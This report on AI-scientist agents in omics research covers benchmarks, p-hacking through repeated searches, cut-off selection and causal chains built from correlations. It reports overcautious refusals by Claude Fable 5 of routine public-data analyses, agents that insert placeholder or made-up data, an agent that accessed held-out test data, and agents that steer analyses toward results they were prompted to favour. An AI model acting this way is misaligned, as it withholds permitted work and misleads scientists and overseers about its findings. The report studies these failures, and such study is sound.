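| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4's decisions were correct only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. About half of its correct decisions came with a p-value too far from the reference. This matters for omics data because corrections such as Benjamini–Hochberg use the exact p-values. An agent that reports 0.0001 instead of 0.01 reaches the same decision in a single test, but among thousands of tests the error may move a protein from well below the cut-off to near the top of the list.

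Fisher-R1-14B is a small open model that the researchers trained on simulated problems with known p-values. Most of its reward during training depended on how close its p-value was to the known one. It outperformed GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, which suggests that better training can remove some of these errors without a larger model. But damaged data remained difficult. The smaller version, Fisher-R1-7B, gave a correct decision with a close p-value in 57.2% of tasks with undamaged data and 23.1% of tasks where the researchers had added noise or other faults. The comparison does not include models released after spring 2026, which may do better.

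### Larger files and longer analyses

These tasks mostly begin with already-processed data. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out the computational work of a whole study from raw data. The researchers work at Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos. They gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, an average of 67 gigabytes each, along with the research objective and instructions on which tools, settings and comparisons to use. The agents had to reproduce 138 results in total, such as tables of gene activity or lists of enriched pathways. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning, a threshold the researchers set with help from domain experts.

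GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48, meaning that on average about half of its results in each study passed. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. These are low scores for agents that had been told which methods to use. However, some failures had little to do with science. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.41, partly because it saved some results in the wrong format in three studies.

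The amount of data made a large difference. Models averaged 0.37 on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 gigabytes and 0.10 on those with more than 100. (Even the smallest of these datasets is too large for Kosmos.)

The effect of longer analyses is less clear. Results one step from the raw data, such as counts of each transcript, passed 30% of the time. Results two steps away, such as lists of genes that differ between groups, passed 44% of the time, and those three or more steps away passed 24%. Accumulating errors alone can't explain the rise between one step and two. Some kinds of result are probably easier to match than others, and a list of the most strongly affected genes may change little when the underlying counts differ slightly. The drop at three or more steps is consistent with early errors carrying forward, but it could also reflect harder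 types of analysis.

Koch and colleagues used a language model to label what went wrong in each attempt. The lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as the average one to stop too early or keep repeating a failing step. They also more often contained made-up or placeholder data instead of real results. Wrongly configured methods were less common in the lowest-scoring attempts, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can misconfigure anything. The failures in better attempts are harder for a user to detect, because a table from a wrongly configured method looks like any other table, while a missing file is obvious.

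### Whether newer models do better

Progress on GeneBench-Pro has been fast. OpenAI's best model scored below 5% when work on the original version of the benchmark began, and in June 2026 OpenAI predicted that models might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of the year. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, reports a score of 37.1%, which means the model still fails more than three of every five problems. The announcement also reports 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 28.7% in June, so only about five of the eight points gained since June come from the new model. The rest presumably reflects a change in how OpenAI ran the test.

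The other benchmarks show no steady improvement from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at level 1 of DISCERN but two points lower at level 2, and GLM-5.3 scored almost five points lower than GLM-5.2 at level 2. These differences are small compared with how much each model's scores vary between areas, so they do not show that newer models are getting worse, but they suggest that anyone who replaces the model in an AI scientist should retest the system on the analyses that matter.

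Some of the strongest models are hard to test because they refuse many of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 answered only 108 of the 181 tasks in DISCERN's first two levels and refused the rest, including four that all eight other models solved perfectly. The refused tasks are routine analyses of public data and were not clearly harder than the ones it answered. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of its GeneBench-Pro results because they refuse most of the questions. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life-science organisations access under different safeguards, and Huang and colleagues have applied to it so they can repeat the DISCERN test.

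### What an answer key leaves out

To grade answers automatically, benchmark developers have to limit the choices an AI scientist can make. Koch and colleagues prescribe the method because an agent that chose an equally valid alternative could produce a different table and fail. Li and Ho simulate all their data and design each problem so that only one answer is defensible. They point out that real data often permit several reasonable analyses. An agent working on a real tumour dataset has to choose between them, but GeneBench-Pro excludes problems where experts could reasonably disagree about that choice.

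Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data driven biological discovery*, come closer to testing whether agents can interpret a dataset. Their benchmark, BAISBench, uses real measurements of gene activity in single cells. Agents label the cell types in 15 datasets and answer 193 multiple-choice questions about the biological conclusions of 41 published studies. Six bioinformaticians with graduate-level training completed the same tasks to provide a human baseline. Luo and colleagues conclude that AI scientists can support such research but still fall short of fully autonomous discovery. The multiple-choice format makes answers easy to grade, but it also gives the agent a list of explanations to consider. And because the conclusions are already published, a model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of deriving it from the dataset.

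Published answers can also be wrong. An agent would lose points for avoiding a mistake made in one of the BixBench3 studies. Simulated data do not have this problem, but they can contain only the faults their designers thought of.

The scores also don't translate into an error rate for real use. Huang and colleagues planted problems in about four-fifths of level 1 tasks and three-quarters of level 2 tasks, but nobody knows how common such problems are in the datasets scientists give to PROTEUS or Kosmos. If they are rarer, missed defects will be less frequent than in the benchmark and false alarms more frequent. Real runs also have no answer key to show which analyses failed.

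P-Bench tests one hypothesis at a time and does not cover correction for multiple testing. An agent that gets every P-Bench task right could therefore still report many false findings if it tests thousands of proteins without correction.

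## Searching until a result looks significant

An agent that runs many tests and reports only the few best-looking results can report mostly false findings, even if it chooses suitable tests and runs them correctly. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 possible links between molecules and a disease, 100 of the links exist, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting a link that exists. At the 0.05 level, the agent finds about 50 real links, and about 45 of the other 900 appear significant by chance. Nearly half of its significant results are therefore false. If only 10 of the 1,000 links exist, about nine in ten significant results are false. A reviewer who checks the code won't find the problem, because each test was run correctly.

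Open-ended discovery is probably closer to the second case, because a system that chooses its own questions tests many links that nobody had a reason to expect.

### 228 million pairs

PROTEUS's version of the kidney cancer data contains 12,291 proteins and 18,578 transcripts. The number of ways to pair one protein with one transcript is

12,291 × 18,578 = 228,342,198.

If no protein were related to any transcript, an average of 5% of these pairs, or about 11.4 million, would still have a p-value below 0.05, even if the tests were not independent. But cells switch many genes on and off together, so chance correlations also come in groups, and the number in a particular dataset could be well above or below this average. If one gene in a pathway correlates with a protein by chance, others in the pathway often do too, and the result looks like biological confirmation.

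PROTEUS doesn't have to examine every pair. If it has chosen to study the protein STAT3, it can test only that protein against the 18,578 transcripts, which lowers the expected number of chance results to 929. However, PROTEUS chooses proteins partly based on its earlier results from the same data. If it picked STAT3 because it ranked high in a scan of all proteins, the relevant number of tests is the number in that scan.

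The tool that correlates proteins with transcripts has settings for a minimum correlation and a maximum p-value, but not for a p-value corrected for multiple testing. A minimum correlation shortens the list, but how many chance results it removes depends on the number of samples. The table gives approximate figures for 94 tumours (the number with transcript data in the original study) and 231 samples (the size of the dataset that Qu and colleagues list).

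| Samples with both measurements | Weakest correlation with p < 0.05 | Weakest correlation that passes Bonferroni for all pairs | Chance pairs with a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 750,000 |
| 231 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 800 |

PROTEUS reduces the results that pass earlier checks to 36 hypotheses per dataset. The prompt for the last step tells the model that there are often many reasonable hypotheses and that it "can freely select the most interesting ones". Readers see the 36 hypotheses but not the results that the model left out.

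### Selection inside the tools

Some of the selection happens before the language model receives any results. In one mode, PROTEUS's survival tools compare patients with high and low levels of a molecule. They try different cut-offs between "high" and "low" and keep the one that gives the most significant difference in survival. With 100 patients ranked by the level of a protein, a tool could compare the top 50 with the bottom 50, then the top 49 with the bottom 51, and so on. The model receives only the result for the best cut-off. Qu and colleagues describe no correction for this search.

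Cancer researchers have long used the same method, choosing the cut-off that gives the lowest p-value, and statisticians have long warned against it. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, estimated that this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%. A p-value of 0.002 from the best cut-off is about as strong evidence as an ordinary p-value of 0.05. Among the published results Altman recalculated, the p-values for two tumour markers in one breast cancer study rose from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06.

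Ognibene, Pezzolo and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple, Test-Based Method to Control the Overestimation Bias*, found a similar rate in a simulation. They generated 12,000 artificial genes with no relation to survival, in groups of 20 to 200 patients. The best cut-off gave a significant result for about 37% of the genes, compared with about 5% for a split at the median. At 37%, a scan of the 12,291 proteins in the kidney data would produce about 4,500 false results, instead of about 615 at 5%.

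Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, deliberately reproduced the problem using data from real patients. An earlier study had linked high activity of the gene TMEM164 to poor survival in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Donnini and colleagues analysed the measured activity without a cut-off and found no significant association with survival in any of three patient groups. They then searched each group for the best cut-off. In their results, a hazard ratio above 1 means that patients with high activity died sooner.

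| Patient group | Patients | Hazard ratio at the best cut-off | p-value before correction | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGGA-693 | 104 | 1.83 | 0.0041 | 0.094 |
| CGGA-325 | 73 | 1.79 | 0.0295 | 0.498 |
| TCGA | 153 | 0.71 | 0.0825 | 0.700 |

The first row alone would look like a publishable discovery. In the third group, the best cut-off pointed in the opposite direction.

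Human researchers still search for cut-offs in this way. The breast cancer study *Identification of a 9-gene autophagy-related signature for predicting prognosis* (2026) screened genes with an online tool's "auto select best cutoff" option to avoid missing candidates. An agent that writes its own code could easily learn to do the same from such papers.

Methods for correcting the p-value have existed for years. *PrognoScan*, a database for checking whether genes predict survival, searches for the best cut-off and then adjusts the p-value with a formula. Ognibene and colleagues used permutation. They shuffled survival times among patients, repeated the cut-off search on the shuffled data, and counted how often it produced a difference at least as large as the real one. This brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%.

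The corrected test misses many real effects in small studies. When Ognibene and colleagues simulated a modest real effect, the test detected it 11% of the time with 20 patients and 58.5% with 160. Permutation is also slow, because the search must be repeated for every shuffle. The smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give is about 0.0001, but the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg limit for 12,291 proteins is about 0.000004. Reaching that limit would take about 250,000 shuffles per protein.

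It is easier not to search for a cut-off at all. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, splitting at the median or another percentile chosen in advance introduces no bias, though it discards information. PROTEUS's survival tools also have a mode that needs no cut-off because it runs a Cox regression on the measured level. This mode could miss an effect that appears only above some threshold, but removing the cut-off search would eliminate this source of false positives from every future run.

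PROTEUS can also retry a tool that finds no significant results. After each attempt, the model receives the number of results that passed and up to five examples. As a partial safeguard, the prompt says that low success rates are normal and that the model should not try to raise them. But if no attempt has produced a significant result, the model must "always adjust parameters and retry", with a limit of three attempts.

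Raising the maximum p-value from 0.01 to 0.05 allows weaker results into PROTEUS's memory, where they can influence later steps, but it doesn't change the p-values themselves. Changing the type of correlation or the groups of patients creates a new test. Three independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. Repeated tests of the same data overlap, so the actual chance would be between 5% and 14%. Finding nothing is sometimes the correct result, but the prompt doesn't let the model accept it on the first attempt.

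### An experiment with no effect to find

Unlike a cut-off search, which follows a fixed rule, a language model decides what to try next after seeing each result. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues measured how many false positives this adaptive choice adds. In real records of book sales, classified advertisements, beer reviews and Formula 1 races, they randomly labelled each unit, such as a book or a driver, as treated or untreated. The labels had no effect on the outcomes, so every significant treatment effect was a false positive.

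Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. A model had ten rounds to change the background information that the analysis adjusted for, such as a user's past ratings. After each round, it was shown the estimated effect and the p-value. It then chose which analysis to report to a product team that wanted to know whether the effect was significant.

In a second version, which He and colleagues call Lock Before Reveal, the data arrived in ten batches. The model had to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. It could use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches.

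| Procedure | False positives, range across models | False positives, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the full data | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Each analysis fixed before its data are revealed | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| First analysis only, with no search | Not applicable | 7.5% |

He and colleagues then took the analyses that the models had proposed under Lock Before Reveal, ran them all on the full data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The analyses were the same, so the protection must have come from fixing the analysis before seeing the results.

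The first analysis alone gave more false positives than the expected 5%, so the search explains only about four of the 11 percentage points. Some of the remaining excess must have another cause, perhaps confidence intervals that are slightly too narrow for the smaller datasets.

The models in this experiment could change only the adjustment, so the four points aren't directly comparable with the 37% from cut-off searches. The treatment, outcome and set of records stayed the same, and because the treatment was random, every reasonable adjustment estimated the same effect. An agent with a tumour dataset can also change the outcome, the patient groups and the molecules it examines, so its false-positive rate is likely to be higher, although this experiment didn't measure by how much.

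### Opposing conclusions from the same data

The agents with opposing beliefs in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* had more of these choices. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief. The topics were gut bacteria and body mass index, immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, and teenagers' social media use and mental health. Every agent had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to favour a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds of ten, varying the outcome, sample, method and control variables, then chose one as its main finding.

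For the gut question, the agents analysed data from 5,912 people. Those told to believe in a link reported larger effects than those told to be sceptical. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. The average estimates of human teams with opposing views differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage-point increase in the share of immigrants. For agents told to hold opposing views, the difference was 0.020.

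Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions. The gap between them was 0.008, or 40% of the gap with the real data, and came from the agents' choices alone.

Agents with opposing beliefs obtained almost the same average result in the first round, but their averages moved apart as they decided what to try next. The gap widened again when each agent picked its final model. One pair of agents shows how this could happen without obvious misconduct. Both found a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them. The adjustment is sensible, but an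 agent that makes it only when a result is unwelcome will reach biased conclusions.

The AI reviewer that passed 86% of the final analyses ran on a different model from the agents, and its pass rates were similar for opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40 analyses, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of them. The reviewers received a description of the chosen analysis and had to say whether it contained a serious error. They could correctly answer no without knowing that the agent had fitted 99 other models.

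These gaps may be smaller in ordinary use. The prompt reminded the agents of their beliefs before every round, and Miao and colleagues mention two other studies in which a directional prompt shifted results only modestly unless it explicitly asked for manipulation. But an AI scientist that has to produce discoveries resembles an agent told to believe in an effect, because both start by assuming there is something to find.

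### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that describes how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run. An analysis path *A* is the full set of choices that leads from a dataset *D* to a result, and *T*(*D*, *A*) is the result of following it, such as an estimated effect. Π is a probability distribution over acceptable paths, which specifies how likely an analyst is to take each one. If the reported result is *t*₀, the m-value is

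m(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*₀] },

where *A* is a random draw from Π. In words, one finds the share of analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one and the share with a result at least as high, takes the smaller share and doubles it. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks what would happen with other data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks what would happen with other analyses.

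Miao and colleagues estimated Π for the immigration question by running 60 agents, 20 with each of the opposing beliefs and 20 with neither. The agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. One human team had reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors below zero, a result with an extremely small p-value. The m-value of that result was 0.03, so only about 65 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least that low.

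If a reported result were a random draw from Π, it would have a 5% chance of an m-value below 0.05. Of the 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value that low, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Some of this excess may reflect selective reporting, but some may come from human teams using methods that the agents did not try. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that was absent from the agents' set.

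The m-value therefore depends on which paths someone has declared acceptable. In the immigration data, analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while those based on the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The same negative result, from the same data and analysis, looks ordinary in a set dominated by the first measure and extreme in a set dominated by the second. A research group could make its result look typical, deliberately or not, by filling the set with variations on its own method.

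Miao and colleagues checked part of this dependence by building a second set with a different agent and model. The m-value fell on the same side of 0.05 with both sets for 93% of the human analyses. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but both sets came from the same protocol, and models trained on similar literature may overlook the same alternatives.

An m-value also can't show whether a claim is true. If every analysis in the set ignores the same confounder, a false result will be typical and have a high m-value. A true result will have a low m-value if few analysts would think of the only correct analysis. The m-value is most useful as a warning that a significant result depends on unusual choices.

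### What the remedies cost

An m-value applies to one fixed question, but open-ended systems test many. Mapping the immigration question cost about $100. At that price, mapping one question for each of the 36 hypotheses PROTEUS generated about the kidney data would cost an affordable $3,600, but it would not account for the other questions PROTEUS explored before arriving at those 36.

Correcting for every test in a run deals with that problem directly and takes almost no computing time, but it reduces sensitivity. With 94 tumours, a Bonferroni correction across all protein–transcript pairs would discard any correlation weaker than about 0.60. Controlling the false discovery rate is usually less strict, but it also needs a complete list of valid p-values. A p-value from the best of 50 cut-offs has to be corrected for that search before it is added to the list.

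An agent's tests are hard to count when it writes its own code. It might plot the data, drop two outliers, change the scale and run the test again, which could count as one test or several. The number of tests also grows during the run, so a result that passes correction for multiple testing in the second hour may fail by the tenth. Some methods, including those based on e-values, allow for a growing number of tests, but the system must still count all of them.

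Holding out data removes the need to count every test run during the search. The system searches one part of the dataset as freely as it likes, writes down a few hypotheses and tests them on the rest, so only those few tests require correction. However, both stages have a smaller sample. A test on all 115 patients in the kidney study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 91% of the time, compared with about 62% for a test on half of them. For claims about drug response, half the data would contain only 13 or 14 responders.

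He and colleagues measured a similar loss of precision in experiments that did have an effect. They let a model use three of the ten batches to find a better adjustment, then estimated the effect from the other seven. Losing three batches would by itself widen the confidence interval by about 20%. The better adjustment offset most of this widening, but the interval was still 2 to 7% wider than with all ten batches and no adjustment.

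Held-out data also provide an independent test only once. If the agent sees that a hypothesis has failed, revises it and tests it on the same patients, those patients have become part of the search. The system therefore has to keep the agent away from the held-out data until the end of the search, which can be difficult. In DiscoveryAgent, for example, an agent accessed the test data.

Lock Before Reveal makes better use of the data because it uses each batch first as evidence and then to improve the next analysis. When there was a real effect, its intervals were 13 to 17% narrower than unadjusted ones. But most of the experiments used batches of 300 units, and splitting the kidney study's 27 responders into ten batches would leave fewer than three per batch on average. The guarantee of an unbiased estimate also depends on random assignment to treatment, which most omics datasets lack. In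 such data, fixing the analysis in advance would still prevent choosing an analysis by its result, but it would not remove confounding.

Researchers usually fix an analysis in advance by preregistering it, which means publishing their hypothesis and method before collecting the data. This is difficult with a language model because anyone can run it repeatedly in private before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the complete procedure along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researchers then run the procedure on the first eligible model released. They can't adjust their prompts to suit that model before registering because it doesn't exist yet.

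Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which a model labels text and the true answer is known. In one, the model judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, though people almost certainly wrote all of them. In the other, it compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged on which day they ate fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, looking for any that produced a false effect.

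On the next model, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which it disappeared in six of seven cases. The method detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement with the same model did. But the false effects were small shifts. A diary result counted as one if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, while statistical significance would have required 59%.

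The method adds little delay, since the average wait for a new model was 14.5 days, but it solves only part of the problem for omics data. If the registered procedure is a fixed piece of code that correlates two columns, a new model will run the same code on the same tumours and get the same p-value, however many columns someone searched to find those two. Waiting for a new model helps when the model's judgement affects the result, for example when it labels cell types or reads clinical notes. It could also stop a scientist from rewording the objective and rerunning an AI scientist until a report looks attractive. The scientist would have to register one objective and accept the next model's report, or its refusal to work on biology. This would not prevent the AI scientist from searching for a significant result within that run.

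A full log of every analysis, including the discarded ones, makes the other remedies easier to apply and check. Agents can produce this log automatically, whereas human analysts rarely keep one. Miao and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could use the description of an analysis alone to predict whether its result would be positive or negative. Given one analysis with a positive result and one with a negative result, the model would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. An auditor with a complete log could therefore check for bias by seeing whether an agent had mostly tried choices that favour one conclusion.

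A log is easy to store but hard to read in full, because an average Kosmos run produces 42,000 lines of code. In practice, another program would have to do most of the reading. A log also covers only the runs that someone chooses to share. If a laboratory runs a system five times and publishes only the most interesting report, even a complete log of that run will not include the other four. A log also does not show what the agent would have done if the data had looked different. If an agent chooses its only test after a plot suggests which one will succeed, the p-value will be too small even though the log shows just one test.

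## Joining statistical links into an explanation

A statistical link is a tested association between two measured things, such as a protein level and patient survival. An explanation of how a disease works usually joins several links into a chain. Even if a system chooses the right tests, corrects for every search it has made and finds only real links, the explanation it builds from them can still be false.

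### A kidney cancer hypothesis, link by link

Qu and colleagues present one of PROTEUS's kidney cancer hypotheses as a case study. According to the hypothesis, variants of HFM1, a gene known mainly for its role in the cell divisions that produce eggs and sperm, lower the amount of PFDN6. PFDN6 is part of prefoldin, which helps newly made proteins fold. The shortage of prefoldin would make the cell's DNA repair complexes unstable. The cell would react by attaching a phosphate group to the protein HMGXB4, and this would make the packaging of the cell's DNA more flexible.

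PROTEUS began with an association between HFM1 variants and the phosphorylation of HMGXB4. It then searched for transcripts and proteins that might connect the two, and chose PFDN6 from the candidates because of prefoldin's function.

| Step in the hypothesis | Basis |
|---|---|
| HFM1 variants go with more phosphorylation of HMGXB4 | Tested association |
| HFM1 variants reduce PFDN6 | Tested association, to which the model added a cause |
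| Less PFDN6 impairs prefoldin | General knowledge that PFDN6 is part of prefoldin |
| Impaired prefoldin destabilises DNA repair complexes | The model's inference |
| Unstable repair complexes cause phosphorylation of HMGXB4 | The model's inference, alongside a scan for proteins associated with this phosphorylation |
| The phosphate group makes DNA packaging more flexible | The model's inference from where the group sits on the protein |

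The data therefore support at most three associations, between the variants, PFDN6 and the phosphate group. Nobody measured prefoldin's activity, the stability of the repair complexes or the packaging of the DNA. In the text of the hypothesis, a loss of prefoldin "may" destabilise the complexes, but the title omits the "may".

The choice of PFDN6 is also weak evidence. If none of the 12,291 proteins had a real connection to HFM1 or HMGXB4, about 31 would still pass tests against both at the 0.05 level if the tests were independent (12,291 × 0.05 × 0.05). The expected number is higher because the variants and the phosphorylation are already associated with each other. A language model that knows something about each of these proteins can probably write a plausible story about one of them.

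The first link may also be based on very few patients. The original study found 6,487 mutations across 113 tumours, or roughly one for every three human genes. Unless PROTEUS's file also includes inherited variants, few tumours are likely to have a mutation in HFM1.

In the other case study, on lung cancer, PROTEUS linked four proteins to the recruitment of gamma delta T cells, a type of immune cell that can attack tumours. Patients with one subtype of tumour did worse despite these recruitment signals. PROTEUS had also found that a protein called CDH5 was more abundant in tumours with MAP2K2 mutations and correlated with another protein, TRIOBP. GPT-4o joined the two sets of results by proposing that CDH5 and TRIOBP help build a barrier that keeps the T cells out. The dataset lists the amounts of molecules in each sample but not where in the tumour they are, so it can't show a barrier. The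 proposal also removes the conflict between the recruitment idea and the survival data, and a model that can always add such a step will rarely have to give up an explanation.

Kosmos has produced chains with a similar gap. In one run, it analysed gene activity in the brains of ageing mice. In neurons from a region vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease, flippase genes became less active with age. Flippases keep a fat called phosphatidylserine on the inner side of the cell membrane. In microglia, the brain's immune cells, genes for engulfing other cells became more active. Kosmos proposed that the neurons expose the fat on their surface, a known signal for microglia to engulf a cell.

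Mitchener and colleagues found both changes again in a second mouse dataset and saw a similar trend in human brains, which makes the two measured links more credible. However, all of these datasets measure gene activity, not where the fat is, so the step that joins the links remains untested.

### Why correlations do not add up to a chain

Suppose A correlates with B, and B correlates with C. It is tempting to conclude that A also correlates with C. But when the first two correlations are known, the third can lie anywhere in the range

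r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)].

The product is the correlation A and C would have if they were connected only through B. The square root allows for the variation in A and C that B does not explain.

The formula can be understood geometrically by drawing each measurement as an arrow, so that the correlation between two measurements is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53°. If A and C are each 53° from B, they may point in the same direction, with a correlation of 1, or lie on opposite sides of B, 106° apart, with a correlation of −0.28. A and C can therefore be negatively correlated even when both have a fairly strong positive correlation with B.

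| r(AB) and r(BC) | Lowest possible r(AC) | r(AC) if the connection runs only through B | Highest possible r(AC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

When A correlates positively with B, and B with C, a positive correlation between A and C is guaranteed only if r(AB)² + r(BC)² is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above 0.71. With 94 tumours, a correlation of 0.20 is enough to reach p < 0.05, but two links of that strength put almost no constraint on the correlation between A and C.

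The formula also assumes that all three correlations come from the same samples. In the original kidney study, Zhang and colleagues measured proteins in 115 tumours but phosphosites in only 66. If an agent uses every available sample for each test, it may calculate the links of a chain from different groups of patients, and then even this wide range does not apply.

One way to check a chain of links is to test the correlation between its two ends directly. PROTEUS already had this result for HFM1 and HMGXB4, because it started from that result. The check is less useful for longer chains. If each of five links has a correlation of 0.6 and the ends are connected only through the chain, the correlation between them is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Neither 94 nor 231 samples would be enough to detect this reliably, so a correct chain could easily fail the test.

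### Other explanations for the same links

If A, B and C all correlate with one another, an analyst can ask how much of the connection between A and C remains after adjusting for B. The partial correlation measures this:

r(AC, adjusted for B) = [r(AC) − r(AB) × r(BC)] / √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)].

If the correlations among A, B and C are all 0.6, the partial correlation between A and C after adjusting for B is about 0.38, so B does not account for the whole connection. If the correlation between A and C is instead 0.36, the partial correlation is zero, as one would expect if A affects C only through B. But it would also be zero if the chain ran from C to A, or if B influenced both, so the adjustment can't establish the direction of causation. A partial correlation above zero can count against a chain, but some correlation will remain even when the chain is correct if the measurements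 of B are noisy.

Confounding can create the links themselves. PROTEUS receives a description of the kidney data that lists both tumours and normal tissue among the samples, but the listed settings of its correlation tools include no way to select only the tumours. If two molecules are unrelated within tumours and within normal tissue, but both are two standard deviations higher in tumours, their correlation would be 0.5 in a dataset with equal numbers of tumour and normal samples. Since hundreds of proteins differ between kidney tumours and normal tissue, an agent could build many chains from such pairs, and these would replicate in another dataset with the same mixture.

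Sometimes the proposed direction of cause and effect is wrong. A mutation that a tumour acquired, unlike an inherited variant, can be a result of the tumour's proteins. A tumour with poor DNA repair collects mutations throughout its genome, and one of them may fall in HFM1. If poor repair also leads to more phosphorylation of HMGXB4, the same association appears even if the HFM1 mutation has no effect. The DNA repair problem would then come first in the causal chain, whereas PROTEUS placed it in the middle.

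The links can also hold in different patients. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8 in half of the patients and none in the other half, while B and C have a correlation of 0.8 only in that other half. If the averages and spreads are the same in both halves, each link has an overall correlation of 0.4, which is easily significant with 94 tumours. But A and C are unrelated in both halves, and an explanation that runs from A through B to C would not apply to any patient in the study, because no patient has both links.

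### How errors build up

Even without these problems, a chain is less reliable than its links. In an audit of Kosmos, experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis. If a chain has five links, each is right 85.5% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right

0.855⁵ ≈ 0.46,

or 46% of the time. For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, each link would have to be right about 98% of the time.

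Errors in a real run are unlikely to be independent, but however they depend on each other, the whole chain is right between 27.5% and 85.5% of the time. Each of the five links is wrong 14.5% of the time. The chain is least reliable if no two links are ever wrong together, because at least one link is then wrong 5 × 14.5% = 72.5% of the time. It is most reliable if the links are always right or wrong together, because it is then right as often as any single link.

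When links share a cause of error, the chain's reliability moves towards the higher figure. For instance, if an agent mixes up the sample labels, all five links may be wrong, but in runs without this mistake all five may be right. However, the wrong links will then often agree with each other, which will mislead a scientist who takes their agreement as confirmation.

One mistake can also lead to the next. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports on a chemistry agent that made a small error and kept going, and asks what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer. The low pass rate for the later steps in BixBench3 may be an example of errors carrying forward.

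The calculation covers only whether each link is right. As the earlier examples show, five correct links may still be joined wrongly. On the other hand, a conclusion can be true even if a step leading to it is false.

### What the Kosmos audit found

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to classify each as supported or refuted. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses to check data-analysis statements and searched for papers to check literature statements. Synthesis statements, the third type, interpret or combine results and go beyond any single analysis or paper.

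The counts below follow from the published percentages. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the statements were independent.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

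The synthesis figure is the most relevant to explanations but the least certain, because it is based on 19 statements. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is probably real (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02), but its size could be very different in another sample. Statements from the same report share a dataset and a line of reasoning, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

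The choice of reports also matters, and Mitchener and colleagues do not explain how they chose the three they call representative. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes Kosmos or collaborated on the runs. Three reports are also too few to show how much accuracy varies between, for example, a small metabolite study and a large genetic one.

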